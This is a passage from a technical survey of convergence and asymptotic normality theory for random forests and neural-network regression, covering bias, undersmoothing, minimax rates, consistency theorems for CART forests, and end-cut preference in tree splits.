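# Convergence and asymptotic normality of random forests and neural-network regression: what is proved and what is not

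## What do pointwise convergence, uniform convergence and asymptotic normality mean?

Regression estimates how the average of one quantity, the outcome, depends on others, the inputs. For example, it can estimate the average recovery time of patients of a given age and weight. The regression function gives this average for every possible input. Nonparametric methods estimate that function without assuming it has a particular form, such as a straight line. Random forests and neural networks are two of the most widely used. A random forest, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree divides the space of inputs into cells and predicts, for each cell, the average outcome of the observations in it. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of simple functions, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights in those layers until the output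 fits the data.

Random forests and neural networks often predict well on average, but a researcher who reports an estimate for one particular input usually also wants an interval that contains the true value in, say, 95% of samples. Whether a method can provide such an interval depends on how its error at single inputs behaves as the sample grows. Statisticians describe this behavior with a few standard guarantees.

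### The model and the guarantees

The data consist of n independent observations of a pair (X, Y), where X holds d inputs and Y is the outcome. The model is

Y = m(X) + ε,

where m(x) is the average outcome among cases whose inputs equal x, and the noise ε has mean zero at every x. The symbol m̂(x) stands for an estimate of m(x) from the n observations.

The regression function is also the best possible predictor under squared error. Kohler (2025), in *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression*, starts from the standard identity behind this fact. For any prediction rule f,

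E|f(X) − Y|² = E|m(X) − Y|² + ∫ |f(x) − m(x)|² P(dx),

where P is the distribution of the inputs. No rule can reduce the term E|m(X) − Y|², which is pure noise. The integral is the average (L2) error of f, in its squared form. Comparing two methods by their squared error on fresh test data therefore amounts to comparing their average errors, which is one reason why so much of the theory concerns this quantity. An estimate converges on average if the integral, with m̂ in place of f, goes to zero as n grows.

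Pointwise convergence concerns one input at a time. It holds at x if, for every tolerance δ > 0, the probability that |m̂(x) − m(x)| exceeds δ goes to zero. The speed may differ from one x to the next. Uniform convergence, or convergence in the sup-norm, requires that the largest error over all inputs,

sup over x of |m̂(x) − m(x)|,

goes to zero in the same sense.

Asymptotic normality adds a statement about the distribution of the error. Let se(x) be the standard error, meaning the standard deviation of m̂(x) over repeated samples. The estimate is asymptotically normal at x if

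(m̂(x) − m(x)) / se(x)

approaches the standard normal distribution. Since a standard normal variable lies between −1.96 and 1.96 with probability 95%, the interval m̂(x) ± 1.96 se(x) then contains m(x) in about 95% of large samples. In practice the researcher must estimate se(x) too, and the interval remains valid if the ratio of the estimated to the true standard error approaches 1. A confidence band is the more demanding object: a set of intervals, one for each x, that together contain the whole function with a stated probability.

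### Which guarantee implies which

Uniform convergence implies both pointwise and average convergence, because neither the error at one input nor the average error can exceed the largest error. The reverse implications fail. For example, if the error at sample size n is zero except for a spike of fixed height on the interval (0, 1/n), then the error at each input and the average error both go to zero as n grows, but the largest error does not.

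Suppose there is a single input, uniformly distributed on [0, 1]. Let m̂ equal m everywhere except on an interval of width 1/n around x = 0.5, where it is wrong by exactly 1. The average squared error is then 1/n, and its square root shrinks like n^(−1/2), as fast as the error of a correctly specified straight-line fit. But at x = 0.5 the estimate is wrong by 1 at every sample size. A test on fresh data would hardly reveal this, since only about one test case in n falls in the interval.

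Small changes to the example show that the other implications fail too. If the spike's position is random and independent for each n, the chance that it covers any given x is at most about 1/n. The estimate then converges at every fixed x, but the largest error is still 1. If instead the spike sits on the open interval from 0 to 1/n and has height √n, every fixed x eventually lies outside it, so pointwise convergence holds, but the average squared error is n × 1/n = 1 for every n. Pointwise convergence does imply that the average squared error goes to zero when the estimates and m stay within fixed bounds. This covers forests with bounded outcomes, because a forest's prediction is an average of observed outcomes.

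Spikes also occur outside textbook constructions. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu, 2025) studies trees that estimate how a treatment's effect varies between people. Even when the true effect is the same for everybody, the trees' largest error can shrink more slowly than any power of n, although their average error is small.

Smoothness is what rules spikes out. If the error function m̂ − m has slope at most L, an error of height h at one input cannot disappear abruptly; it must extend over a region of radius about h/L. In d dimensions that region has volume of order (h/L)^d, so the average squared error is at least of order h² (h/L)^d. Solving for h gives

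largest error ≤ constant × L^(d/(2+d)) × (root average error)^(2/(2+d)).

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks*, use the general version, in which the exponent on the average error is 2β/(2β + d) for an error function with d inputs and smoothness β (the number of derivatives it has, which can be fractional). With very many derivatives, the exponent is close to 1 and the largest error shrinks almost as fast as the average error. If the function has only a bounded slope (β = 1) and ten inputs, the exponent is 1/6, so a root average error of 0.01 guarantees only that the largest error is at most a constant multiple of 0.46. Ding and colleagues show that for linear regression on bounded inputs, the average and largest errors differ by at most a constant factor. Tree estimates jump at the border of every cell,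 so the argument does not apply to them and uniform convergence needs a separate proof.

A lemma in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) shows that random functions on a closed and bounded set converge uniformly if they converge pointwise and their slopes stay below a random bound that does not grow with n. This holds because the errors on any finite grid of points all become small together, and bounded slopes prevent a large error between neighbouring grid points.

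Asymptotic normality at x implies pointwise convergence at x if the standard error goes to zero, but neither pointwise nor uniform convergence implies asymptotic normality.

### Bias, standard error and undersmoothing

The estimator divides the range of the input into bins and predicts, in each bin, the average outcome of the observations there. Statisticians call it a regressogram or histogram estimator, and a single tree works the same way once its cells are fixed. The estimator's error has two parts, bias and random error. Bias is the gap between the mean of m̂(x) over repeated samples and m(x). It arises because the bin contains observations at inputs other than x, where m takes other values. The typical size of the random error is the standard error. In the lecture notes *Nonparametric Regression*, Chen (2025) derives a bias of order 1/M and a variance of order M/n for M equal bins on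 [0, 1]. Narrower bins reduce the bias but raise the variance because each contains fewer observations.

Suppose m(x) = 2x, the noise has standard deviation 1, the input is uniform on [0, 1], and n = 1,000,000. Bins of width 0.01 hold about 10,000 observations each, so the standard error is 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The estimate's mean is the value of m at the bin's centre. The edge of the bin is 0.005 from the centre, so the bias there is 2 × 0.005 = 0.01, as large as the standard error.

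What does this do to a nominal 95% interval? Armstrong and Kolesár (2016), in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression*, work with the ratio t of bias to standard error. The coverage, the probability that the interval contains the true value, is approximately

Φ(t + 1.96) − Φ(t − 1.96),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At t = 0 this is 95%. At the bin's edge t = 1, and it is about 83%. The interval at the centre still has its 95%, and the average over the whole bin is roughly 91%, so the shortfall is easy to miss in an overall check.

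More data does not improve coverage at the edge if the bin width is always chosen for the best accuracy. In this example a bin of width h has edge bias h and standard error 1/√(nh), which are equal at h = n^(−1/3). That is 0.01 for a million observations and 0.001 for a billion. The estimate converges uniformly under this rule, but coverage at the edge is 83% at every sample size.

The usual remedy is undersmoothing, which means averaging over smaller regions than would give the most accurate estimate. With bins of width 0.001 and the original million observations, each bin holds about 1,000 of them. The standard error rises to 0.032, the edge bias falls to 0.001, and coverage is about 95%. The general rule h = n^(−1/2) gives this bin width at n = 1,000,000 and makes the ratio of bias to standard error shrink like n^(−1/4). However, the interval is now about three times as wide, and its width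 shrinks like n^(−1/4), more slowly than the error of the more accurate estimate, which is of order n^(−1/3).

The example also shows why the centre of the limiting distribution matters. The ratio in the definition of asymptotic normality splits into

(m̂(x) − E m̂(x)) / se(x) + (E m̂(x) − m(x)) / se(x),

where E m̂(x) is the estimator's own mean. The random part approaches the standard normal distribution for both bin widths, by the ordinary central limit theorem, because every bin contains many observations. Only with the narrow bins does the bias part vanish. A theorem that proves normality around E m̂(x) is correct in either case, but the interval it justifies is an interval for E m̂(x). Chen makes the same point about kernel regression, which averages outcomes with weights that fall with distance from x: the standard interval has the right coverage for the estimator's mean and can miss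 the regression function. To turn such a theorem into a confidence interval for m(x), someone must also prove that the bias is small compared with the standard error. For a histogram this takes one line. For estimators that choose their own cells from the data it is often the hard part.

One alternative to undersmoothing is to subtract an estimate of the bias. *On the Effect of Bias Estimation on Coverage Accuracy in Nonparametric Inference* (2015) proves that the resulting intervals have coverage at least as accurate as that of undersmoothed intervals, provided that the standard error also includes the variability of the estimated bias. Another alternative is to keep the accurate estimate and widen the interval. Armstrong and Kolesár replace 1.96 by a larger number that depends on the worst possible t. For t = 1 it is about 2.65, which gives a half-width of 0.026 in the example, against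 0.062 for the undersmoothed interval. This method requires the researcher to know a bound on the slope of m.

### The best possible rates

The balance between bias and standard error also determines how fast any method can converge. Suppose the bins are cubes of side h in d dimensions and m has smoothness β ≤ 1. A bin contains about n h^d observations, so the standard error is of order (n h^d)^(−1/2), while the bias is of order h^β. The two are of the same order at h = n^(−1/(2β+d)), where the error is of order n^(−β/(2β+d)). With β = 1 and d = 1, this is the n^(−1/3) rate in the example.

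*Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators* (Stone, 1980) proves that no estimator has a better exponent for the error at a single point, for any β > 0. The proof compares a function with the same function plus a small bump of width n^(−1/(2β+d)) and height of order n^(−β/(2β+d)). The bump is as tall as the smoothness class permits at that width, and n observations are too few to distinguish the two functions reliably. Any estimator must therefore err by about half the bump's height or more on at least one of them, with a probability that does not vanish as n grows.

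For the error over a whole region, Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, established the minimax rates, the fastest at which any estimator can shrink its worst-case error over a class of functions:

- root average error: n^(−β/(2β+d))
- largest error: (log n / n)^(β/(2β+d))

Papers that report the squared average error, as Kohler does, double the exponent to 2β/(2β+d). The logarithm appears because uniform convergence requires controlling many nearly independent errors at once, and the largest of M standard normal variables is typically about √(2 log M). So in the best case, uniform convergence is slower only by a logarithmic factor. Some simple methods attain the uniform rate. Neumeyer, Rabe and Trabs (2025) prove this for histograms when β ≤ 1 in *Asymptotic confidence bands for the histogram regression estimator*. *Optimal Uniform Convergence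 Rates and Asymptotic Normality for Series Estimators* (2014) proves it for least-squares fits of splines and wavelets, which can exploit higher smoothness.

The number of inputs, d, matters far more than the logarithm, because halving the root average error requires a sample 2^(2 + d/β) times as large.

| Inputs d | Factor for β = 1 | Factor for β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 |
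| 5 | 128 | 23 |
| 10 | 4,096 | 128 |
| 20 | about 4.2 million | 4,096 |

If m has ten inputs and we know only that its slope is bounded, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data. This curse of dimensionality applies equally to forests, neural networks and histograms. Kohler notes that the only way to avoid it is to assume more about the structure of m, for example that it is a sum of functions of one input each.

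### Two senses of "uniform"

"Uniform" has two meanings in this literature. A result that is uniform over inputs bounds the largest error over all x for one true function m. A result that is uniform over functions gives a guarantee that holds for every m in some class at the same sample size.

Stone's definition of a rate for the error at a single point is uniform over functions only. A rate r is achievable if some estimator satisfies

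lim (c → ∞) lim sup (n → ∞) sup over m of P(|m̂(x) − m(x)| > c n^(−r)) = 0,

where x is fixed and the supremum runs over the class of possible regression functions. Without that supremum, the estimator could do well on each function eventually while being arbitrarily bad, at any given n, on some function in the class.

Confidence intervals have the same weakness. In the example with a million observations and bins of width 0.001, undersmoothing worked because the slope was 2. If the slope near x were 63, the edge bias would be 0.032, equal to the standard error, and coverage would fall back to 83%. A large enough sample fixes this for any fixed m, but at that sample size some steeper function will again have poor coverage. Armstrong and Kolesár therefore describe undersmoothing as implicitly choosing, at each n, the steepest function for which the interval is trustworthy. They call an interval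 honest if its coverage holds uniformly over a stated class. This is unrelated to honest trees, whose splits are chosen without the outcomes later averaged in their cells. In their simulations with 500 observations, the intervals that relied on the usual data-driven smoothing widths, which theory justifies one function at a time, each had very poor coverage in at least one of six designs.

A good confidence band is uniform in both senses. Neumeyer and colleagues prove that their undersmoothed histogram band satisfies

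lim inf (n → ∞) inf over m of P(m(x) lies in the band for all x) ≥ 95%.

The phrase "for all x" inside the probability makes the guarantee uniform over inputs, and the infimum outside the probability makes it uniform over functions. The band must be wider than a set of pointwise intervals. If 1,000 bins each have an independent 95% interval, about 50 of the intervals miss the true value, and the chance that none do is practically zero. To contain the whole function with probability 95%, the standard error must be multiplied by about 4.05 instead of 1.96.

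Their simulation shows how far pointwise and uniform coverage can differ, even with the wider multiplier. It used 800 observations, two inputs, 36 square cells and a function that becomes infinitely steep along a circle. With noise of standard deviation 1, the band contained the function at 98% of the inputs on average, but the estimated probability that it contained the whole function was 0.00 because of the bias near the circle. When the noise's standard deviation rose to 5, the bias mattered less, and the probability rose to 0.61.

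All of this assumes a class of functions with a known bound on their slope or some other measure of roughness. The researcher has to supply that bound because, without further assumptions, no method can learn it from the data and keep its coverage over the whole class, according to impossibility results that Armstrong and Kolesár cite.

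## What has been proved about Breiman's original random forest?

Breiman's forest is harder to analyze than a histogram because its cells depend on the outcomes. This dependence has slowed the theory for 25 years. The main results concern the average error, for modified versions of the algorithm and restricted classes of regression functions. *CART Random Forests as Sequential Allocation over Random Opportunity Sets* (2026) still describes these forests as largely a black box.

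### The 2001 algorithm

Biau and Scornet (2015), in *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, set out the algorithm together with the default settings of its standard implementation, the R package randomForest. To grow one tree, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Draw n observations from the data with replacement. This bootstrap sample contains some observations several times and misses about 37% of them.
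2. Start with one cell, the whole input space.
3. In each cell, pick some of the d inputs at random as candidates, by default a third of them.
4. Split the cell by the CART rule, at the candidate input and threshold that most reduce the squared error.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every cell holds fewer than five observations.
6. Predict, at any x, the average outcome of the bootstrap observations in the cell of x.

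The forest repeats this 500 times with fresh random draws and averages the trees' predictions.

The CART rule takes its name from *Classification and Regression Trees*, the 1984 book by Breiman and others that introduced it. Suppose a cell A holds N observations with average outcome Ȳ. A split of input j at threshold z sends N_L observations to the left and N_R to the right, with averages Ȳ_L and Ȳ_R. The rule maximises the reduction in squared error,

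L(j, z) = (1/N) [ Σ_A (Y_i − Ȳ)² − Σ_left (Y_i − Ȳ_L)² − Σ_right (Y_i − Ȳ_R)² ],

which simplifies to

L(j, z) = (N_L N_R / N²) (Ȳ_L − Ȳ_R)².

For example, let four observations have inputs 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 and outcomes 1, 2, 6 and 7. A split between the second and third gives (2 × 2/16) × (1.5 − 6.5)² = 6.25, and a split after the first or the third gives 3. The algorithm therefore splits between 0.2 and 0.6, by convention at their midpoint, 0.4.

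A stand-alone CART tree considers every input at every split, uses the full data, and is usually pruned (cut back) afterwards to avoid overfitting. Breiman's forest leaves its trees unpruned and relies on averaging them to reduce noise.

### Why the algorithm is hard to analyse

If m is constant and the outcomes are pure noise, the CART rule still splits where the noise on the two sides happens to differ most. The average is then too high on one side and too low on the other. The ordinary law of large numbers and central limit theorem, which require independent errors with mean zero, therefore do not apply to a cell's average. Scornet, Biau and Vert (2015) point out in *Consistency of Random Forests* that a theorem Stone proved in 1977 gives consistency fairly easily when the cells do not depend on the outcomes. That theorem does not apply to CART splits, because they depend on the outcomes.

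The usual proof that bias vanishes shows that the diameter of every cell goes to zero. The CART rule does not guarantee this either, because it can split on x1 repeatedly and never on x2, which leaves cells that are thin in x1 but as wide as the whole input space in x2. This is harmless if m does not depend on x2, but the proof has to rule it out if m does.

The individual trees are also inconsistent. When a cell contains one observation, the tree's prediction there includes all of that observation's noise, however large n is. Only averaging over trees can remove this noise, and only if different trees use different observations at x.

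This can fail with a single input. Suppose each tree grows until every cell holds one distinct observation. All splits fall midway between neighbours, so a tree predicts at x the outcome of the nearest observation in its bootstrap sample, whatever order the CART rule chose for the splits. The nearest observation in the full data belongs to about 63% of the bootstrap samples, so it has weight 0.63 in the forest. The second nearest has weight 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.23, the third 0.09, and so on. The variance of the forest's prediction is the noise variance σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.46 σ² for every large n, so the forest is not consistent. Stopping at cells of up to five observations lowers the variance, but the forest still averages only a few neighbours at any sample size. With more inputs, the number of observations that can share a cell with x grows like a power of log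 n, and the argument no longer applies.

### Consistency for additive functions

Scornet and colleagues proved the first consistency theorems for forests that use the CART rule. They assume that m is additive,

m(x) = m₁(x₁) + … + m_d(x_d),

with continuous components, that the inputs are uniform on the unit cube, and that the noise is Gaussian with constant variance. They replace the bootstrap by a subsample of s observations, drawn without replacement, and stop each tree at t cells. If s and t go to infinity and t (log s)⁹/s goes to zero, the average error goes to zero.

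The condition on t is purely asymptotic, since (log s)⁹ is about 18 billion when s is a million. If the noise is bounded, the exponent falls from 9 to 1, and t only has to stay well below s/log s, which is about 72,000 when s is a million.

Additivity matters because it guarantees that some split reduces the population error in any cell where m varies. With uniform inputs, the gain from splitting on x_j depends only on m_j, so if no split reduces the error, every m_j is constant in the cell, and so is m. The proof compares the real tree with a theoretical tree whose splits use the whole population instead of the sample. As the theoretical tree gets deeper, the variation of m inside the cell containing x goes to zero, even if the cell does not shrink in every direction. As n grows, the first few splits of the real tree approach the theoretical ones. The limit on t keeps enough observations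 in the cells to average out the noise. This argument works for s = n and even for a single tree, so the theorem does not show any benefit from averaging over trees.

Scornet and colleagues also treat fully grown trees, which have one observation per cell, so averaging over trees has to reduce the variance. They require s log n/n to go to zero, where s is the subsample size. An observation can affect the forest's prediction only through trees whose subsample includes it, so its weight is at most s/n. The contribution of single observations to the variance is then at most of order (s/n) log n, where the factor log n allows for the largest squared noise term among the n observations. In the one-input example, small subsamples spread the weight over about n/s neighbours instead of two or three.

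The remaining terms are products of the noise terms of two different observations. These average to zero when the splits ignore the outcomes. With CART splits they may not, so the theorem adds a further condition. One version requires that any two outcomes have a vanishing influence on which observations end up in the same cell as x. The other requires that the correlation between an observation's noise and its presence in that cell vanish quickly. Both hold trivially without noise. Scornet and colleagues state that they do not know whether the condition holds in general, so their theorem for the trees closest to Breiman's is conditional. They add that their argument does not extend to convergence at a fixed x, because it controls the cells only on average over x.

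Klusowski (2021), in *Universal Consistency of Decision Trees in High Dimensions*, stays closer to the original in other respects. He keeps the bootstrap and the random choice of q candidate inputs, and assumes nothing about the distribution of the inputs. The trees have depth at most K, meaning at most K splits between the whole space and any final cell. For bounded outcomes, the expected squared average error is at most

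2 × inf over additive g of { ‖m − g‖² + (d/q) V(g)²/(K + 3) + C 2^K log(nd)/n }.

Here ‖m − g‖² is the average squared distance between m and g, V(g) is the total amount the components of g rise and fall over their ranges, and C is a constant. The bound holds for any m, but it goes to zero only if additive functions can approximate m arbitrarily well. Because d enters the last term only through its logarithm, the number of inputs can grow almost as fast as exp(√n) if V stays bounded and q remains a fixed share of d. The default q = d/3 makes the bound at most three times as large as it would be if every input were tried.

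The bound shrinks slowly, like 1/log n when K = ½ log₂ n. If V = 1 and q = d, the middle term is about 0.15 at a million observations, where K is about 10. Halving it requires K = 23, or about 70 trillion observations. Klusowski did not know whether this rate is the best possible for CART on additive functions.

### Rates when every split removes enough error

Faster rates follow from a stronger assumption called sufficient impurity decrease, which Chi, Vossler and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Asymptotic Properties of High-Dimensional Random Forests*. It requires a constant λ > 0 such that every rectangular cell has a split that removes at least a fraction λ of the variance of m within the cell. The assumption does not require m to be additive. It holds, for example, for step functions of one input and for functions that rise or fall at a rate bounded away from zero in each relevant input.

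If the forest tries a fraction γ of the inputs at each split, the bias of trees of depth K shrinks roughly like (1 − γλ)^K. Estimating the splits and cell averages adds error that shrinks like a small power of 1/n, with an exponent below 1/8 for the squared error. Chi and colleagues allow d to grow like any power of n, but restrict K to less than a quarter of log₂ s. With a million observations, this permits about 31 cells per tree, each with some 32,000 observations on average, while Breiman's default produces hundreds of thousands of cells. They bound the forest's error by bounding its trees one at a time, so the bound again shows no gain from averaging.

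Mazumder and Wang (2023), in *On the Convergence of CART under Sufficient Impurity Decrease Condition*, sharpen the rate for a single tree that tries all inputs, with bounded noise. Up to logarithms and constants, the squared average error of a tree of depth K is at most

(1 − λ)^K + 2^K/n.

The first term is squared bias, which every level of splits cuts by the factor 1 − λ. The second is variance, which doubles with every level because the number of cells doubles. The two balance at K = log₂ n/(1 − log₂(1 − λ)), where the error is of order

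n^(−φ), with φ = −log₂(1 − λ)/(1 − log₂(1 − λ)).

For m(x) = x with one uniform input, halving a cell removes three quarters of the variance of m within it, so λ = 3/4 and φ = 2/3, the minimax rate for a function with bounded slope and one input. At a million observations the formula gives K = 7, so there are up to 128 cells, close to the 100 bins of the most accurate histogram.

λ is small when there are many inputs. If m is the sum of ten uniform inputs and the cell is a cube, each input contributes a tenth of the variance. The best split halves the range of one input and removes three quarters of its share, so λ = 0.075 and φ is about 0.10. At that rate, halving the root mean squared error would take about 900,000 times as much data, compared with 4,096 times at the minimax rate for functions of ten inputs with bounded slope. Part of this gap comes from the proof, because λ describes the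 worst cell and most cells have better splits. Mazumder and Wang acknowledge that their values of λ for additive functions are probably not the best possible.

Vu and Watson (2026), in *Minimax Rates and Spectral Distillation for Tree Ensembles*, relax the condition and prove the first minimax rate for forests with greedy CART splits. They require only that a group of successive splits together remove a constant fraction of the remaining error in the main components of m, so a single split may achieve little. The rate applies to functions that averages over random tree partitions can represent well, with an index r that measures how well. Forests with about n^(1/(r+1)) cells per tree attain a squared average error of order n^(−r/(r+1)), the best order any estimator can guarantee over this class. This result is for splits chosen using the true population gains. For splits chosen from the data,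 the error bound has an extra logarithmic factor, under a sample version of the condition. The theorem does not cover sparse additive functions, which depend on only a few of many inputs, because they need too many cells to satisfy its assumptions.

All of these theorems change Breiman's algorithm, mostly by stopping the trees early.

| Result | Regression function | Data for each tree | Size of trees | Squared average error |
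|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scornet and colleagues, limited trees | additive, continuous | subsample, s ≤ n | t cells, t much smaller than s | goes to zero |
| Scornet and colleagues, full trees | additive, continuous, plus unverified condition | subsample, s much smaller than n | one observation per cell | goes to zero |
| Klusowski | additive | bootstrap | depth about ½ log₂ n | order 1/log n |
| Chi and colleagues | every cell has a good split | subsample, s ≤ n | depth below ¼ log₂ s | small power of 1/n |
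| Mazumder and Wang | every cell has a good split | all data, single tree | depth proportional to log n | n^(−φ), up to logarithms |
| Vu and Watson | groups of splits remove enough error | subsample, s ≤ n | about n^(1/(r+1)) cells | n^(−r/(r+1)) |

### The XOR function

The simplest function that violates sufficient impurity decrease is "exclusive or", or XOR. Let the inputs be uniform on the unit cube, and let m(x) = 1 when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ exceeds 1/2, and m(x) = 0 otherwise. A tree with four cells represents this function perfectly. But consider the first split, at any threshold z of x₁. For every value of x₁, the chance that x₂ lies on the opposite side of 1/2 is one half. The average of m is therefore 1/2 on both sides of the split, and the reduction in population error is

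z(1 − z) × (1/2 − 1/2)² = 0.

The same holds for x₂ by symmetry, and for all other inputs because m does not depend on them. The variance of m over the whole cube is 1/4 and no split reduces it, so no λ > 0 satisfies the condition.

Smooth functions can fail in the same way. Chi and colleagues give the example (x₁ − 1/2)(x₂ − 1/2), which averages to zero over x₂ for any fixed x₁.

In real data, noise determines the first split of XOR, and Mazumder and Wang note that this split then tends to land near the edge of the cube. If it instead falls at x₁ = 0.3, then in the left cell m depends only on whether x₂ exceeds 1/2, and one more split removes all the variance. In the right cell, splitting x₂ at 1/2 removes (3/7)², or about 18%, of the variance. With only two inputs, a forest may therefore learn XOR by accident, so the failure of the condition does not prove that the forest is inconsistent.

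With many irrelevant inputs the accidents become rare. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, made this rigorous for inputs that take the values −1 and 1 with equal probability, where XOR is the product x₁x₂. Suppose someone deletes x₁ from the data. The outcome is then independent of all remaining inputs, so a greedy tree picks its splits at random. The tree grown on the full data follows the same path until it happens to choose x₁, and the same reasoning applies with x₂ deleted. A path has only about log₂ n splits, so the probability that the path to a given x ever uses x₁ or x₂ is at most

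2(log₂ n + 2)/(d − 1).

If a path uses neither relevant input, the tree's prediction there contains no information about m. With 101 inputs and 8.4 million observations, the probability that a path uses at least one of them is at most one half, so the tree's expected squared error is at least half the variance of m, even without noise. The same argument holds for forests with bounded outcomes, but with a weaker constant, and on noiseless XOR data it gives the same lower bound at 201 inputs. For both trees and forests, the sample must therefore grow exponentially with the number of inputs to keep the error below this bound. A tree chosen by exhaustive search would need only a multiple of log d observations.

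The proof applies to CART and to every other greedy rule that scores an input using only that input's values and the outcomes in the cell, because no such rule can detect a pair of inputs that matter only together.

Tan and colleagues also nearly characterise which functions cause the problem. Any function of binary inputs is a weighted sum of products of inputs, such as x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The function has the merged-staircase property if these products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. The example has this property because x₃ is the only new input in its last product, but the function x₁x₂ does not. CART trees and forests need exponentially many observations to learn a function without the property. For functions that have it, barring exceptional coefficients, a number of observations proportional to log d is enough for a CART tree.

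The change from one case to the other is gradual. For the function a·x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with small a, the property holds, but the error stays large until n is at least of order 1/a², which is about 10,000 observations when a = 0.01.

### The limit theorem in the number of trees

One central limit theorem does cover Breiman's forest, and it needs no assumption about the shape of m. Scornet (2014), in *On the asymptotics of random forests*, holds the data fixed and lets the number of trees B grow. Let m̂_B be the forest with B trees and m̂_∞ its limit, the average over all possible random draws. He proves that

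√B (m̂_B(x) − m̂_∞(x)),

as a function of x, approaches a Gaussian process, meaning a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Breiman's forest qualifies because its thresholds lie midway between observations. A fixed data set therefore allows only finitely many different trees.

The theorem describes simulation noise, which is how much the prediction would change if the computer grew another B trees from the same data. A confidence interval for m(x) must reflect how much the prediction would change with a new sample. In the one-input example, with a million trees, the simulation error at x is less than a thousandth of the noise's standard deviation σ, but the forest's typical error is still √0.46 σ ≈ 0.68σ. An interval built from the simulation error would shrink to a point at the wrong value as more trees were added. Limit theorems in the sample size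 exist only for modified forests.

The simulation noise also has a simple effect on accuracy. Scornet shows that the squared average error of the forest with B trees equals that of the infinite forest plus 1/B times the average variance between trees. With Gaussian noise the second part is at most

(8/B) × (M² + σ²(1 + 4 log n)),

where M bounds |m|. For M = σ = 1 and a million observations, about 46,000 trees guarantee that it is below 0.01. Consistency of the infinite forest therefore carries over to finite ones if B grows faster than log n, which is why most theorems assume infinitely many trees.

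### A bound over all trees at once

The difficulty that the splits depend on the outcomes has a direct remedy: prove a bound for every tree that the data could possibly produce. It then holds for the tree that the CART rule selects, however it selects it. Wager and Walther (2015) do this in *Adaptive Concentration of Regression Trees, with Application to Random Forests*. For any division of the input space into cells, they compare the fitted tree with its population version, which predicts in each cell the true mean outcome there instead of the sample average. If every cell holds at least k observations and every split leaves at least a fixed fraction α of a cell's observations on each side, then with high probability the largest difference between the two, over all inputs and all such trees, is of order

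√(log d × log n / k).

The standard error of an average of k outcomes is of order 1/√k, and the logarithms appear because the bound must hold for all trees at once. Each split leaves at least the fraction α on each side, so a cell results from at most a constant multiple of log n splits. Each split chooses among d inputs, so the logarithm of the number of cells the bound must cover is of order log d × log n. The square root of this logarithm enters the bound for the same reason that Stone's uniform rate contains a logarithm. Wager and Walther also prove a lower bound of the same order.

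The result is uniform over inputs, unlike the theorems on average error. But it bounds only the random part of the error, not the distance between the population version of the tree and m. For the XOR function, a tree that never splits on x₁ or x₂ predicts about 1/2 everywhere and satisfies the bound, although its error is about 1/2 at every input.

The bound is also uninformative for cells as small as Breiman's. With ten inputs and a million observations, log d × log n is about 32, so the expression under the square root exceeds 6 at k = 5, and the bound falls to the order of 0.1 only when cells hold about 3,000 observations. Finally, the bound requires each split to leave at least a fraction α of the cell's observations on each side. This excludes the splits near a cell's edge that the CART rule tends to make when the signal is weak, and those splits can make CART's uniform convergence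 arbitrarily slow.

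## Why can trees grown by the CART rule fail to converge uniformly?

When m is flat within a cell, the CART rule splits on noise, and the split often lies so close to the cell's edge that only a few observations fall on one side. Statisticians call this tendency end-cut preference. On the smaller side, the tree predicts the average of those few outcomes, so its error can be large even in a very large sample. Breiman and his co-authors proved a version of end-cut preference in their 1984 book. They showed that with one input and a constant m, the smaller side of the first split holds a vanishing share of the observations as the sample grows.

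### Why the largest noise value lies near the edge

Suppose a cell holds N observations, sorted by one input, and m is constant within it. A split after the i-th observation puts i outcomes on the left and N − i on the right. Let

Z_i = (Ȳ_L − Ȳ_R) / (σ √(1/i + 1/(N − i)))

be the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The reduction in squared error equals σ² Z_i²/N, so the CART rule picks the position with the largest |Z_i|.

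Every Z_i is approximately standard normal, so no single position has an advantage over another. But neighbouring positions are much more alike in the middle of the cell than at its edges. For i < j, the correlation between Z_i and Z_j is

√( i(N − j) / (j(N − i)) ).

In a cell of a million observations, the values of Z at split positions 500,000 and 501,000 have correlation 0.998, so the thousand positions between them give Z effectively one chance to be large. The first thousand positions give it several chances, because they contain about ten doublings (from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4 and so on), and the correlation across each doubling is only about 0.71.

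On the log-odds scale, u = log(i/(N − i)), the correlation between two positions is e^(−|u − u′|/2), which depends only on the distance between them. With normal noise, the peak is therefore about equally likely to lie anywhere on this scale. For a million observations, the scale runs from −13.8 to 13.8. Positions that leave at least a tenth of the observations on each side lie between −2.2 and 2.2, which is only 16% of the scale. By the same calculation, about half of all first splits leave at most 1,000 observations on one side.

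### A bound on lopsided splits

Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Truth About Causal Trees*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. They assume that m is constant, that the d inputs are independent and continuous, and that the noise is independent of the inputs and has light tails. For 0 < a < b < 1, the limiting probability that the first split uses input j and leaves between n^a and n^b observations on the left is at least

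(b − a)/(2de),

where e is 2.718…. The same holds for the right. Adding up both edges and all inputs, and letting a go to zero, gives a limiting probability of at least b/e that one side holds at most n^b observations. For b = 1/2 and n = 1,000,000, this means a probability of at least 0.18 that one side holds at most 1,000 observations.

The proof replaces the Z values by a Gaussian process, using a central limit theorem that holds at very many positions at once. The order of the observations by one input is unrelated to their order by another, so the d processes, one for each input, are nearly independent and each input is equally likely to be chosen for the split. On the log-odds scale each process is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random path that fluctuates around zero in the same way at all times. By the Darling–Erdős theorem, published in 1956, the largest absolute value of such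 a path over a long stretch is typically about √(2 log log n), which is 2.3 for a million observations.

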